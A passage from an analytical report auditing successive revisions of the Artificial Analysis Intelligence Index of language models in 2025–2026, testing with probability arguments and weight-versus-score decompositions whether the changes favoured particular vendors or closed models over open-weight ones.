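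OpenAI was changing its own figures that same week. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) traces changes to the company's launch post using timestamped copies from the Internet Archive. The scores below are percentages.

| Figure in OpenAI's post | First copy, 3 September | Later that afternoon | By the evening of 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's rate of made-up answers | 4.2 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
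| GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of made-up answers | 12.2 | 9.4 | 12.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath's hardest tier | 87.8 | 78 | 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierMath's hardest tier | 83 | 80.5 | 83 |

Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6%, so for a while its lead over Fable 5.1 looked almost ten points wider than in the first copy. Other changes helped Anthropic. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, Fable 5.1 rose from 56.6% to 58.1% and Opus 5 from 54.5% to 56.4%. OpenAI told Forlini that it had made fixes to give its best estimate of each model's performance, and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by late changes but wanted companies to report what had changed in the test.

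An auditor who compared only the first and last copies would have missed the temporary halving of Astra's rate of made-up answers. Showing that a page stayed the same therefore requires a series of copies, even though two can be enough to show that it changed.

Saved score tables are the third source. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) lists the scores of 85 models on 7 June, nine days before version 4.1. It gives GPT-5.5 a score of 60.2, which agrees with the 60 in lmlearning.cn's copy from a week earlier. When two independent copies agree, a later dispute about the old scores is much less likely.

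Raschka saved the version 4.3.2 scores on 24 October and kept them beside the version 5.0 scores of 2 November. Of the 87 models in the gallery that had a page at Artificial Analysis, only 15 had a version 5.0 total by then. A comparison made that week would have covered only the models the publisher rescored first, which may not be typical.

### Twelve revisions in 15 months

The first table combines the log with the dated announcements. A dash means the information is missing. The list of launches is probably incomplete.

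| Version | Start | Nearest major launch | Stated reason, or main change if none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 5 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, same day | Added IFBench and a newer mathematics test |
| 2.2 | 6 August 2025 | GPT-5, 1 day later | Added AA-LCR |
| 3.0 | 2 September 2025 | GPT-5, 26 days earlier | Added two tests of agents |
| 4.0 | January 2026, day missing | GPT-5.2, in December | Saturated tests, more realistic work |
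| 4.1 | 16 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 7 days earlier | A saturated test, more work with tools |
| 4.1.1 | 6 August 2026 | Claude Opus 5, at least 6 days earlier | More reliable grading |
| 4.2 | 4 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 1 day earlier | Saturation, realism, harder to game |
| 4.3 | 7 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 4 days earlier | Saturation, realism, harder to game |
| 4.3.1 | September 2026, day missing | – | Newer judge models |
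| 4.3.2 | September 2026, by the 29th | – | New statistical model for Elo ratings |
| 5.0 | 27 October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 days earlier | More private tests, harder tasks |
| 5.0.1 | November 2026, day missing | – | More robust grading of CritPt |

The second table lists the scores, and those from just before version 4.0 come from Aigazine, which listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 70, three points behind the leaders. For each revision, the third column compares Anthropic's best model with OpenAI's, using the same two models before and after.

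| Version | First place, before → after | Lead between Anthropic and OpenAI, before → after | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1, 2.2, 3.0 | – | – | – |
| 4.0 | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro (73) → GPT-5.2 (51) | OpenAI by 3 → OpenAI by 2 | Anthropic, which passed Google |
| 4.1 | Claude Fable 5 (64.9 → 60) | Anthropic by 4.7 → Anthropic by 5 | Leading closed models, over open ones |
| 4.1.1 | Claude Opus 5 (– → 63) | – → Anthropic by 2 | Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 |
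| 4.2 | Claude Fable 5.1 (66 → 57) | Anthropic by 5 → Anthropic by 2 | OpenAI's Astra |
| 4.3 | Fable 5.1 (57) → Fable 5.1 and Astra (53) | Anthropic by 2 → tie | OpenAI's Astra |
| 4.3.1, 4.3.2 | Fable 5.1 and Astra (53) → – | Tie → – | – |
| 5.0 | – → Claude Opus 5.5 (58) | – → Anthropic by 1 | Leading closed models, over open ones |
| 5.0.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 (58) → – | Anthropic by 1 → perhaps Anthropic by 2 | – |

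The last row relies on Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November. It gives Opus 5.5 a score of 59, one point higher than at the launch of version 5, and GPT-6 Astra an unchanged 57. The regrading of CritPt in version 5.0.1 may have caused the rise, but a rerun of another test could also have done so.

Small differences in the table mean little because most of the scores are rounded to whole numbers. Each rounded score can be off by up to half a point, so a lead can be off by up to one point and a change in a lead by up to two. Only version 4.2 clearly changed the balance between Anthropic and OpenAI, by three points. Version 4.3's two-point change is at the limit of what rounding could produce. For versions 4.0, 4.1 and 5.0.1, we can't be sure which of the two companies gained.

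### Whether revisions cluster around launches

Suppose 30 major models launch in a year, on random dates. A revision falls within three days of any particular launch with probability 7/365, so its chance of being that close to at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 7/365)³⁰ ≈ 0.44

We know the exact date of eight of the twelve revisions. Three of those eight came within three days of a major launch, and about 3.5 would be expected by chance. With a four-day window, the count rises to five and the expected number to 4.2. Neither result is unusual, but a critic who chose the window after seeing the dates would prefer four days, because that adds version 4.3.

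The formula assumes that launches are spread evenly, but they often come in bunches. Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released new models between 1 and 3 September. Windows of three days either side of those four launches cover only nine days, instead of the 28 they would cover without overlap. If every launch came in a bunch like that, a random date would have less than a 20% chance of being close to one. Even then, three or more out of eight random dates would be close to a launch about one time in six. A careful auditor would count the covered days on a real calendar.

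A revision just before a launch is also much less suspicious than one just after it. Version 2.2 came out the day before GPT-5, so nobody could have designed it in response to GPT-5's public score, although a publisher with early access might have seen a private one. If the window includes only the launch day and the three days after it, a random date has a 28% chance of falling within a window. At that rate, about two of the eight revisions would do so by chance, and two did (versions 2.1 and 4.2).

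Artificial Analysis has said that it held back updates during the recent launches, so a significant result on this test would only confirm that its update dates were not random.

The narrower suspicion about Astra was that a revision came soon after a famous model had scored badly. Suppose there are four such disappointments a year. A random date has only about a 4% chance of falling on the day of one or within the next three days. That figure overstates the evidence against version 4.2, because people picked out this revision for its date. Among twelve revisions with random dates, the chance that at least one falls in such a window is about 41%.

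To do better, an auditor would need a list of disappointing launches drawn up by someone who hadn't seen the revision dates. The list would have to include launches after which the publisher changed nothing.

### Whether revisions keep helping the same vendor

If each revision is equally likely to help or hurt a vendor relative to its main rival, the chance that two in a row help it is 1/4. The chance for five in a row is 1/32, or about 3%, which is low enough to take seriously. Nobody can show five in a row for any vendor on this index. The strongest evidence of a pattern is the two September revisions, which both helped OpenAI against Anthropic.

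A probability of 1/4 would already be weak evidence, and it applies only to a vendor named in advance. Critics suspected the publisher of favouring Anthropic in version 4.1.1 and OpenAI in version 4.2. If they would have complained about two revisions that favoured the same company, whichever of the two it was, the probability is 1/2.

With more vendors, a run of gains for at least one becomes even more likely. Artificial Analysis ranked the best models of seven vendors in its announcement of version 4.2. If each vendor has an even chance of gaining from each revision, the probability that at least one gains from two out of two revisions is about 87%. For five out of five, it is about 20%, compared with 3% for a vendor named in advance. These figures are approximate because they treat the vendors' results as independent, when one vendor's relative gain is another's loss.

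The two September revisions were also, in effect, one decision carried out in two steps. Version 4.2 cut the weights of τ³-Banking and the old edition of Terminal-Bench, and version 4.3 removed both tests, so a model that did badly on them gained from both revisions. If the two revisions count as one, the chance that it would help OpenAI against Anthropic was 1/2.

If the versions are unrelated, the probability of two gains in a row is 1/6 rather than 1/4. A model's leads over its rival in three versions can come in six equally likely orders, and the lead rises twice in only one of them. The probability could be anywhere from 1/6 to 1/2, depending on how the versions are related. Even at 1/6, two gains in a row would not be strong evidence against the publisher.

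A direction test also needs a lot of data to detect a mild bias. If a publisher's revisions helped a favoured vendor 60% of the time, an auditor would need about 150 revisions to have a good chance of detecting the bias. At the recent rate of twelve in 15 months, collecting that many would take more than 15 years. Counting directions can therefore detect only a strong bias, and an even split is weak evidence that a publisher is unbiased.

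Even a clear pattern could have an innocent cause. A vendor might gain repeatedly because the old tests had underrated its models. Lee reported Epoch AI scores that put Astra slightly ahead of Fable 5.1, and both September revisions brought the index closer to those scores.

### The complaint that version 4.1.1 changed the weights

According to Daily News' *Reddit User Accuses Artificial Analysis of Manipulating LLM Index Weights*, a Reddit user accused the company of changing the weights of GDPval-AA and τ³-Banking in version 4.1.1 to keep Claude ahead of open models. Artificial Analysis may never have made that change. After the update, an open model lost first place on the Agentic Index, a separate ranking for work with tools, even though it led by 8% on τ³-Banking and Claude Opus led by only 5% on GDPval-AA.

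In the log for that version, Artificial Analysis lists only the new grader model and a newer edition of τ³-Banking. Neither the log nor the company's announcement mentions weights. The weights could still have changed, since the company left two changes out of the log a month later, but the scores make a large undisclosed change to the main index unlikely. If the company had moved five percentage points of weight from one of the two tests to the other, a model whose scores on them differed by 30 points would have moved by 1.5 points, but most models moved by less than one point.

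The user's figures can also be checked against the weights that Artificial Analysis published in June, which were 20% for GDPval-AA and 14% for τ³-Banking. If the Agentic Index combines the two tests in the same proportion, the open model's lead is

(14 × 8 − 20 × 5) / 34 ≈ 0.35 points

Based on the rounded leads of 8 and 5, the open model should have stayed narrowly in first place, but this isn't enough to confirm the complaint. If the true leads were 7.6 and 5.4, which also round to 8 and 5, Claude would be slightly ahead even if the weights hadn't changed. The new version of τ³-Banking could also have lowered the open model's score enough to move it out of first place.

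The accusation is therefore unsupported, though not disproved. A copy of the Agentic Index's weights from July would settle it, and anyone who makes such an accusation should provide both the old and new weights.

### The gap between open and closed models

Version 5.0 is much better evidence for critics who think that revisions hurt open-weight models. By the publisher's own figures, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12.

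Artificial Analysis counted Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46, as the best open-weight model, although Moonshot had not yet released the weights. 杨 (2026) reported in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that Moonshot had promised to release them by 4 November. The best model that people could download on 27 October scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader. The 12-point figure became the relevant one once the weights were out.

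The 3-point figure must also involve a model newer than version 4.3. When that version launched on 7 September, the leaders had 53 points, and the last of the six highest-scoring models that Artificial Analysis listed had 47. None of the six was open-weight, so the gap was at least six points. It probably fell to three when Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived. The 3-point and 26-point figures aren't comparable, because the first seems to include Kimi K3.1 Pro and the second leaves it out.

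Comparing the same models before and after the change avoids this problem. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, whose weights were already public, scored between 42 and 47 points under version 4.3 and 32 under version 5.0. Astra rose from 53 to 57. GLM-5.3 was therefore 6 to 11 points behind Astra before the change and 25 points behind after it, a far larger shift than rounding could explain.

Earlier revisions had a similar effect. The next table lists the gap between an open-weight model and a leading closed model before and after each revision for which both gaps can be calculated.

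| Revision | Models compared | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | MiniMax M3 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.7 | 12 |
| 4.2 and 4.3 together | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 and Claude Opus 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 5.0, including 4.3.1 and 4.3.2 | GLM-5.3 and GPT-6 Astra | 6 to 11 | 25 |

The first row uses the scores that MEO Advisors saved, and the second uses the 53 points that Willison noted for DeepSeek's model on 17 August. The gap widened all three times, which is more consistent than the pattern for OpenAI or Anthropic. Chance alone would produce this one time in eight even for a group named in advance, so the direction alone is again weak evidence. The size of the changes is more persuasive, because all three are well beyond rounding error.

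The gap between open-weight and proprietary models tended to shrink between revisions. In January, under version 4.0, the best open-weight model, GLM-4.7, trailed GPT-5.2 by nine points, 42 to 51. By June, still under version 4.0, the best open-weight model trailed Claude Opus 4.8 by 6.7 points. Version 4.1 then raised the gap to 12. In the autumn, the gap narrowed to three points under version 4.3 and its patches, and version 5.0 then raised it to 12 again.

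If a publisher switches to a harder version of a test whenever open models catch up, the pattern could reflect bias against those models. It could also arise because open models caught up mainly on ageing tests, where the leaders had little room left to improve and where leaked questions or narrow tuning could raise a score. In that case, the harder version would correct a gap that the old test had understated.

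Another possibility is that harder tests lower weaker models' scores the most, whether the models are open or closed. In Willison's August figures, OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Luna had 52 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 had 53. Under version 4.3, Luna had 38 and the DeepSeek model 36. Luna lost 14 points and the DeepSeek model 17, while Astra lost only eight. So a closed model with a similar starting score fell almost as far as the DeepSeek model, though one pair is too little evidence to confirm the explanation.

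## How much of a rank change came from the method

A vendor can climb a leaderboard because it released a better model or because the publisher changed the method. To separate these causes, an auditor makes a constant-method comparison by scoring the same models under both the old and new methods. If the publisher made several changes at once, the auditor applies them one at a time and records how much each one changes the gap between two models.

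### Keeping the models fixed

The models did not change in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were both out before Artificial Analysis released version 4.2, and both were still at the top under version 4.3. Apart from ordinary variation between runs, Fable therefore lost its five-point lead because the method changed.

Version 5.0 is harder to judge because Anthropic's best model also changed, from Fable 5.1 in September to Claude Opus 5.5 in October. Anthropic and OpenAI were tied when version 4.3 came out, and Anthropic led by one point when version 5.0 did. An auditor would need to score both Anthropic models under the same version to work out how much of that point came from the new method.

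The settings have to stay fixed too. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* gives scores under version 4.3.2 for five levels of reasoning effort. From the lowest level to the highest, Fable scored 47, 49, 51, 53 and 53, and Astra scored 46, 50, 51, 52 and 53. The two models are within a point of each other at every level, so the tie doesn't depend on which level the publisher shows and is unlikely to be a fluke of one run.

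Fable's settings include the weaker Claude models that stand in when a request is blocked. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that these stand-ins helped on 23 of 267 attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1. Counting those attempts as failures lowered Fable's score from 85.02% to 79.03%, so 16 of the 23 had passed. At the test's 10% weight in version 4.2, that difference lowers the index by 0.6 points. An auditor who compared an old score that included stand-ins with a new score that excluded them would wrongly attribute that loss to the revision.

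If the publisher changed only the marking, the auditor can avoid most of the random variation by marking the old answers again instead of rerunning the models. Artificial Analysis re-marked old SciCode answers in September, when it allowed slow programs more time. It now also lists Terminal-Bench 4.1, which has the same 66 tasks as version 4.0 but updated checks. Running both sets of checks on the same saved work would show how the new checks changed the results.

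A change of method can also distort figures other than scores, as it did with the cost per task of Astra and Fable. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Fable's cost at $3.76 on 1 September and $7.63 eight days later. Fable cost about 2.3 times as much as Astra under both methods, so it is more useful to compare the models under one method. Comparing Fable's two costs makes it look as though its price had doubled.

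### Splitting the change into weights and scores

Let dᵢ be model A's lead over model B on test i, and let wᵢ be the weight of that test. Primes mark the new version. A's overall lead is Σ wᵢdᵢ before the revision and Σ w′ᵢd′ᵢ after it, so it changes by

Σ (w′ᵢ − wᵢ)dᵢ + Σ w′ᵢ(d′ᵢ − dᵢ)

The left-hand sum is the effect the new weights would have had if every test score had stayed the same. The right-hand sum is the effect of the new scores, which may come from a new grader, harness or answer key.

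A dropped test has a new weight of zero, so it changes the gap by −wᵢdᵢ. If A led by ten points on a test weighted at 6%, dropping that test shifts the gap by 0.6 points against A. An added test had an old weight of zero, so it changes the gap by w′ᵢd′ᵢ. The auditor doesn't need to know how the models would have done on it earlier.

When a publisher replaces one edition of a test with another at the same weight, the auditor can treat the editions as one test whose scores changed, or as one test dropped and another added. The total effect is the same either way, but the first treatment counts it under scores and the second under weights. A critic who attributes a rank change to the weights and a defender who attributes it to the scores may therefore agree on every number.

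The split also depends on the order of the steps. Suppose a revision raises one test's weight from 10% to 20%, taking the extra weight from a test on which A and B score the same, and a new grader cuts A's lead on the test that gained weight from ten points to four. That test added 1.0 index points to A's lead over B before the revision and adds 0.8 after it.

| Order of steps | Effect of the weight | Effect of the grader | Total |
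|---|---|---|---|
| Weight first | +1.0 | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| Grader first | +0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Average of the two | +0.7 | −0.9 | −0.2 |

Both orders are valid. The 0.6-point difference between them is Σ (w′ᵢ − wᵢ)(d′ᵢ − dᵢ) with its sign reversed, and it arises because the weight and the grader changed together. An auditor can make either change look more important by choosing which order to report, so it is safer to report both or their average. The formula above uses the weight-first order. With more than two changes, the auditor can average each change's contribution over every possible order, which gives its Shapley value, a measure from game theory.

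### From version 4.2 to version 4.3

Version 4.3 is the easier September revision to audit because Artificial Analysis replaced only two tests, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and τ³-Banking, which together carried 15% of the weight. Fable's lead over Astra fell from two points to zero. If replacing those tests caused the whole drop, Astra must have gained an average of about 13 percentage points (2 ÷ 0.15) on Fable across them.

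A good part of this came from Terminal-Bench. Astra leads Fable by 7.1 percentage points on the new edition, which adds 0.71 points to its lead on the index. Fable was ahead on the old edition. The top three results in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1 Benchmark* are 91.4% and 91.0% for Fable at its two highest effort levels and 89.9% for Astra at high effort. Astra at maximum effort, the disputed setting, therefore scored no more than 89.9%, at least 1.5 points behind Fable. The swing between editions was at least 8.6 points, which moved the index gap by at least 0.86 points.

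The effect of the other new test, AutomationBench-AA, is unclear. Artificial Analysis' written announcements don't include Fable's score on the measure that counts towards the index. They list Astra, Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3, with GLM-5.3 at 62.2%. If those were the top three, Fable scored at most 62.2%, and Astra's lead over Fable is worth at least 0.3 index points. On τ³-Banking, Astra's and Fable's scores are both missing. Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* lists three other models at the top, the third with 50.5%, so neither Astra nor Fable can have scored higher.

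Astra's score on GDP.pdf also fell by 2.2 percentage points around the time of the new image handling, but the later article gives no new score for Fable. If Fable stayed at 26.2%, the drop lowered Astra's index score by about 0.2 points relative to Fable's, hurting the model that the revision supposedly helped.

The same calculation for Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol has fewer gaps. Sol's newer scores come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). The results for the old Terminal-Bench come from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), where Astra led Sol by 1.5 points. The table shows how many index points each change added to Astra's position.

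| Change in version 4.3 | Astra against Fable 5.1 | Astra against Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 replaced by 4.0 | +0.9 or more | about +1.8 |
| τ³-Banking removed | unknown | unknown |
| AutomationBench-AA added | probably +0.3 or more | +0.4 |
| New image handling in GDP.pdf | −0.2 if Fable's score held | −0.1 |
| Seven unchanged tests | 0 unless rerun | 0 unless rerun |
| Change in the rounded index gap | +2 | +2 |

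For Sol, the known parts add up to 2.1 points, almost exactly the official change, and Terminal-Bench accounts for most of that total. For Fable, they add up to about one point. The rest could come from τ³-Banking, but Fable would then have led Astra on that test by as much as 21 percentage points. The rest could also come from Astra having scored well below 89.9% on the old Terminal-Bench. A simpler explanation is that the true change was smaller than two points.

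### Rounding and measurement error

Because the index scores are rounded, Fable's true lead under version 4.2 was somewhere between one and three points. Under version 4.3, either model could have led by up to one point. Fable's lead could therefore have fallen by anywhere from zero to four points.

The extremes are unlikely, because all four rounding errors would have to be near their maximum in the same direction. If the errors are independent and every value within the rounding range is equally likely, there is a 95% chance that the gap closed by between 0.9 and 3.1 points. The known parts total about one point, which is just inside that range. Publishing one decimal place would cut the rounding error to a tenth of its size, with no extra work for the publisher.

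Random variation between runs also adds uncertainty. Each model makes 198 attempts on Terminal-Bench 4.0, three at each of its 66 tasks. If every attempt were independent, a score near 55% would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and the difference between two such scores would have a standard error of about 5 points. Astra's 7.1-point lead would then be about 1.4 standard errors. The real error is probably smaller, because models tend to pass or fail a given task consistently. Still, up to half an index point of Astra's gain could easily be due to chance.

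The constant-method comparison also reduces noise. If the publisher reuses its old results on the seven unchanged tests, the errors in those results are the same before and after the revision, so they cancel out and only the changed tests add noise. An auditor can therefore sometimes measure the effect of a revision more precisely than the gap itself.

Vals AI and Artificial Analysis also disagreed about the old test, Terminal-Bench 2.1. Both used the same harness, but Vals AI put Astra ahead of Fable, at 87.27% to 85.02%, while Artificial Analysis had Fable ahead. With Vals AI's figures, the change of edition would have helped Astra by only 0.5 index points instead of at least 0.9. Artificial Analysis's figures are the right ones for auditing the index, because they were used to calculate the score. But Vals AI's result is a good reason to doubt that Fable's old lead on this test was real.

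The new harness could explain some of the swing. Artificial Analysis introduced it together with the new tasks, so an auditor can't use the published scores to separate the two effects. On Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard for edition 2.1, Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 by 2.2 points when both used the Terminus 2 harness, but GPT-5.5 led by 0.3 points when each model used its own vendor's harness. At a 10% weight, that 2.5-point difference would change the gap between the two models by a quarter of an index point, although each score has a margin of error of about two points.

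To separate the effect of the tasks from that of the harness, someone would have to run the old tasks with the new harness, or the new tasks with the old one. The company's separate index of coding agents provides a partial check for Astra and Sol, because both models ran Terminal-Bench 4.0 there in a different harness, OpenAI's Codex. Astra scored 56% and Sol 37%, a 19-point gap, compared with 19.2 points in mini-SWE-agent. The new tasks therefore probably caused most of Astra's gain over Sol. Both models come from OpenAI, though, so this check can't rule out that the harness affected the gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

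### From version 4.1.1 to version 4.2

Version 4.2 narrowed Fable's lead from five points to two. It changed every weight that Artificial Analysis had set in June, so auditing it requires many more component scores.

Artificial Analysis cut GDPval-AA's weight from 20% to 10%, which might look like a favour to Astra because it trailed Sol by about 45 Elo points on that test. Artificial Analysis scales this rating in the same way as AA-Briefcase's, so the gap put Astra 0.45 index points behind Sol at the old weight and about 0.23 at the new one, a gain of about 0.2 points for Astra. Astra gained at least as much on Fable, which was probably further ahead of it than Sol was, because Fable's rating on 1 September was the highest yet on this test.

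AA-Briefcase, the most heavily weighted new test at 15% of the index, helped Astra against Sol but hurt it against Fable. Astra's lead of about 85 Elo points over Sol on this test adds 0.6 index points, while every ten Elo points by which it trails Fable lowers its relative score by 0.075 index points. Whether the test favoured OpenAI therefore depends on which two models you compare.

| Change in version 4.2 | Astra against Fable 5.1 | Astra against Sol |
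|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA cut from 20% to 10% | +0.2 or more | +0.2 |
| AA-Briefcase added at 15% | negative, size unknown | +0.6 |
| GDP.pdf added at 10% | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| AA-Omniscience, not making things up, raised from 4% to 5% | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy, raised from 8% to 10% | unknown | +0.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 cut from 16% to 10% | +0.1 or more | about −0.1 |
| All other changes | unknown | unknown |
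| Change in the rounded index gap | +3 | +4 |

The increases in AA-Omniscience's weight mattered because the models differ so much in how often they make up an answer instead of admitting they don't know. Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 51% for Astra, 72.6% for Fable and 92% for Sol. One extra percentage point of weight therefore raised Astra by 0.4 index points relative to Sol, nearly as much as adding GDP.pdf at a 10% weight.

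The changes with known effects explain about 1.8 of the four points that Astra gained on Sol. The other changes are the removal of GPQA Diamond, the cut in τ³-Banking's weight from 14% to 5%, the rise in CritPt's from 6% to 10%, and smaller changes to SciCode, AA-LCR and Humanity's Last Exam. The change to τ³-Banking or CritPt could each account for close to a point. For example, if Astra had trailed Sol by ten points on τ³-Banking, the cut would have gained it 0.9 points on Sol.

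On these figures, GDP.pdf helped Astra against Fable more than any other measurable change. An auditor looking for a questionable decision should start there rather than with the halving of GDPval-AA, which is easier to notice but had a smaller effect. The size of the effect doesn't show that GDP.pdf was a bad choice.

Artificial Analysis also resampled and re-anchored both Elo-rated tests in this version, so the gaps under the old ratings may have been somewhat different. The publisher includes charts of each model's component scores with its announcements, and an auditor should copy these scores the day they appear because a later revision can replace them.

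### Reweighting that the weights do not show

A test's influence on the ranking depends on its weight multiplied by the differences between models' scores on it, so a publisher can change that influence without changing the weight.

Terminal-Bench kept its 10% weight in version 4.3, but Astra's lead over Sol rose from roughly 1.5 points on the old edition to 19.2 on the new one. The test's contribution to the gap between their index scores therefore grew from about 0.15 points to 1.9. The old edition would have needed an impossible weight of 128% to contribute that much. Greater influence is the intended result of replacing a saturated test, and usually a good reason to do it. But readers who see "10%" in both versions will think the test's influence hasn't changed.

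Removing easy questions also widens the gaps between models' scores, as when Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 CritPt problems that seven leading models had always solved. If two models both have full marks on k of n questions, dropping those k questions multiplies the gap between their scores by n/(n − k), which was 1.75 for CritPt.

This probably narrowed the lead at the top of the table. On the remaining 40 problems, Astra scored 72% at high effort and Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both were among the seven, they would have scored 84% and 77.7% on all 70. Astra's advantage on the full set would then have been worth 0.6 index points, compared with 1.1 on the hard subset. Opus 5.5 led the whole index by one point when version 5.0 came out, and would have led by about 1.5 with the full set at the same weight.

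The factor of 1.75 doesn't apply to weaker models. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 45% on the 40 hard problems, 27 points behind Astra. If it had solved 24 of the 30 removed problems, it would have been 24 points behind on the full set, and pruning would have widened the gap slightly. If it had solved only 18, it would have been almost 33 points behind, and pruning would have narrowed the gap. Removing easy questions widens the gaps between the leading models, but it can help a model that was still getting those questions wrong.

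For Elo-rated tests, the hidden weight is the divisor the publisher uses to scale the ratings. Halving the current divisor of 2000 would make 100 Elo points in AA-Briefcase worth 1.5 index points instead of 0.75, the same effect as doubling the test's weight. Artificial Analysis says it may update reference parameters like this one as models improve. An auditor should treat such an update as a reweighting and ask for the same explanation.

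Moving the anchor is less serious. Adding 50 points to every model's rating leaves the gaps between scores unchanged, unless a model is at the limit of the scale. It becomes a problem if the publisher updates only some models. If Artificial Analysis raised the anchor by 50 points but left older models' frozen ratings alone, each new model would get an undeserved 0.375 index points at a 15% weight. There is no sign that this happened, but comparing an old model's frozen rating before and after an anchor change would show whether it did.

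The choice of measure within a test can have the same effect. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) explains that the test's headline score differs from the one on Zapier's own leaderboard. If the index counted only fully completed workflows instead of giving partial credit, Astra's lead over Fable on this test would be worth about 0.5 index points. A publisher could switch between the two measures without changing any task, weight or model answer.

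### How much the order depends on the weights

Researchers have found that sensible choices about how to rank models can reorder many of them. For *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) recalculated rankings with different selections of tasks from well-known benchmarks and found that the choice of tasks alone could significantly change which method looked best. The title refers to the luck of having one's method judged on tasks that suit it.

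Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compared benchmarks to elections, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. They studied seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more the tasks differed in how they ranked models, the more easily changes that ought to be irrelevant altered the overall ranking. Publishers therefore face a trade-off, because an index whose tests all rank models alike is stable but adds little information to what any one test provides.

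By that reasoning, version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index should be fairly sensitive to its weights. Six models led at least one of its nine tests at launch, and Opus 5.5, the overall leader, led only three.

Details within a single test can also affect rankings. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani et al., 2024) reports that some models moved by as many as eight places when the order of the answer options in multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, or the way of reading off a model's answer, was changed, even though the questions and models stayed the same.

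Artificial Analysis has itself published a comparison of this kind, perhaps unintentionally. It calculates separate indexes for particular fields, mostly by weighting the same component tests differently. Under version 4.3.2, Astra and Fable tied overall, but their scores differed in all four fields scored in the company's comparison of the two models.

| Index | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
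| Overall | 53 | 53 |
| Finance and accounting | 56 | 55 |
| Strategy and operations | 60 | 57 |
| Legal | 60 | 59 |
| Healthcare and medicine | 58 | 52 |

Fable led in all four indexes, although one-point leads between rounded scores mean little. These indexes leave out Terminal-Bench, SciCode and CritPt, which together make up 30% of the overall index. Astra therefore seems to have tied overall because it did better on at least one of those three tests, and it clearly leads on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A law firm had little reason to treat the models as equal just because they tied overall. Fable also led in the Epoch AI programming scores that Lee reported, so Astra's lead at the command line may not extend to software work in general.

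The simplest check on a close result is to drop one test and scale up the weights of the others. If the overall lead is D and the dropped test has weight w and lead d, the new lead is (D − wd)/(1 − w). Without GDP.pdf, Fable's two-point lead under version 4.2 would have been three points. Without Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable's tie with Astra under version 4.3 would have become a lead of about 0.8 points, still within the rounding error.

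It is also useful to calculate how much weight would have to move between two tests to erase an overall lead, D. The amount is D/(dₐ − d_b), where dₐ and d_b are the leader's margins on the test losing weight and the test gaining it. Under version 5.0, Opus 5.5 beats Astra by four points on HLE-Diamond and trails by 11 on CritPt, using Astra's high-effort score. Its one-point overall lead would vanish if about 6.7 percentage points of weight moved from HLE-Diamond to CritPt. That is two thirds of HLE-Diamond's weight, so the lead is less fragile than it looks. Because of rounding, however, the true threshold could be anywhere from zero to 13 percentage points.

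A publisher could go further and report a range of ranks for each model. It would decide how far each weight could reasonably vary, calculate the ranking for many sets of weights within those limits, and report each model's best and worst rank and how often it comes first. The example below uses four tests that make up half of version 5.0. Their weights are scaled up to total 100%, and each may rise or fall by half.

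| Test | Opus 5.5 | Astra | Astra's lead | Weight | Allowed range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 46 | 42 | −4 | 30% | 15–45% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59 | 63 | +4 | 30% | 15–45% |
| HLE-Diamond | 68 | 64 | −4 | 20% | 10–30% |
| CritPt v2 (Hard Subset) | 61 | 72 | +11 | 20% | 10–30% |

With the weights in their published proportions, Astra leads on these four tests by 1.4 points. Its lead grows to 4.1 points if CritPt and Terminal-Bench-Science get as much weight as the limits allow, but Opus 5.5 leads by 1.3 if they get as little as possible. If every permitted set of weights is equally likely, Astra comes first in about 94% of them. Reporting "first in 94% of weightings, never lower than second" is much more informative than reporting only first place. On the full index, Opus 5.5 comes first because it does better on the other five tests taken together.

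With more models, a computer can draw 10,000 sets of weights and count how often each model gets each rank. The result depends on how far the weights are allowed to vary, so the publisher should set those limits before it sees the scores. The simulation should also include each test's measurement error, because a model that keeps its rank under every set of weights may still have got it through a chance high score.

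## What settled earlier disputes over revised rankings

A constant-method comparison shows the effect of a revision but not the publisher's motive for making it. Three disputes from long before September 2026, over revised rankings of countries, computer chips and early open language models, show what kind of evidence can reveal motive.

### Chile's fall in the Doing Business ranking

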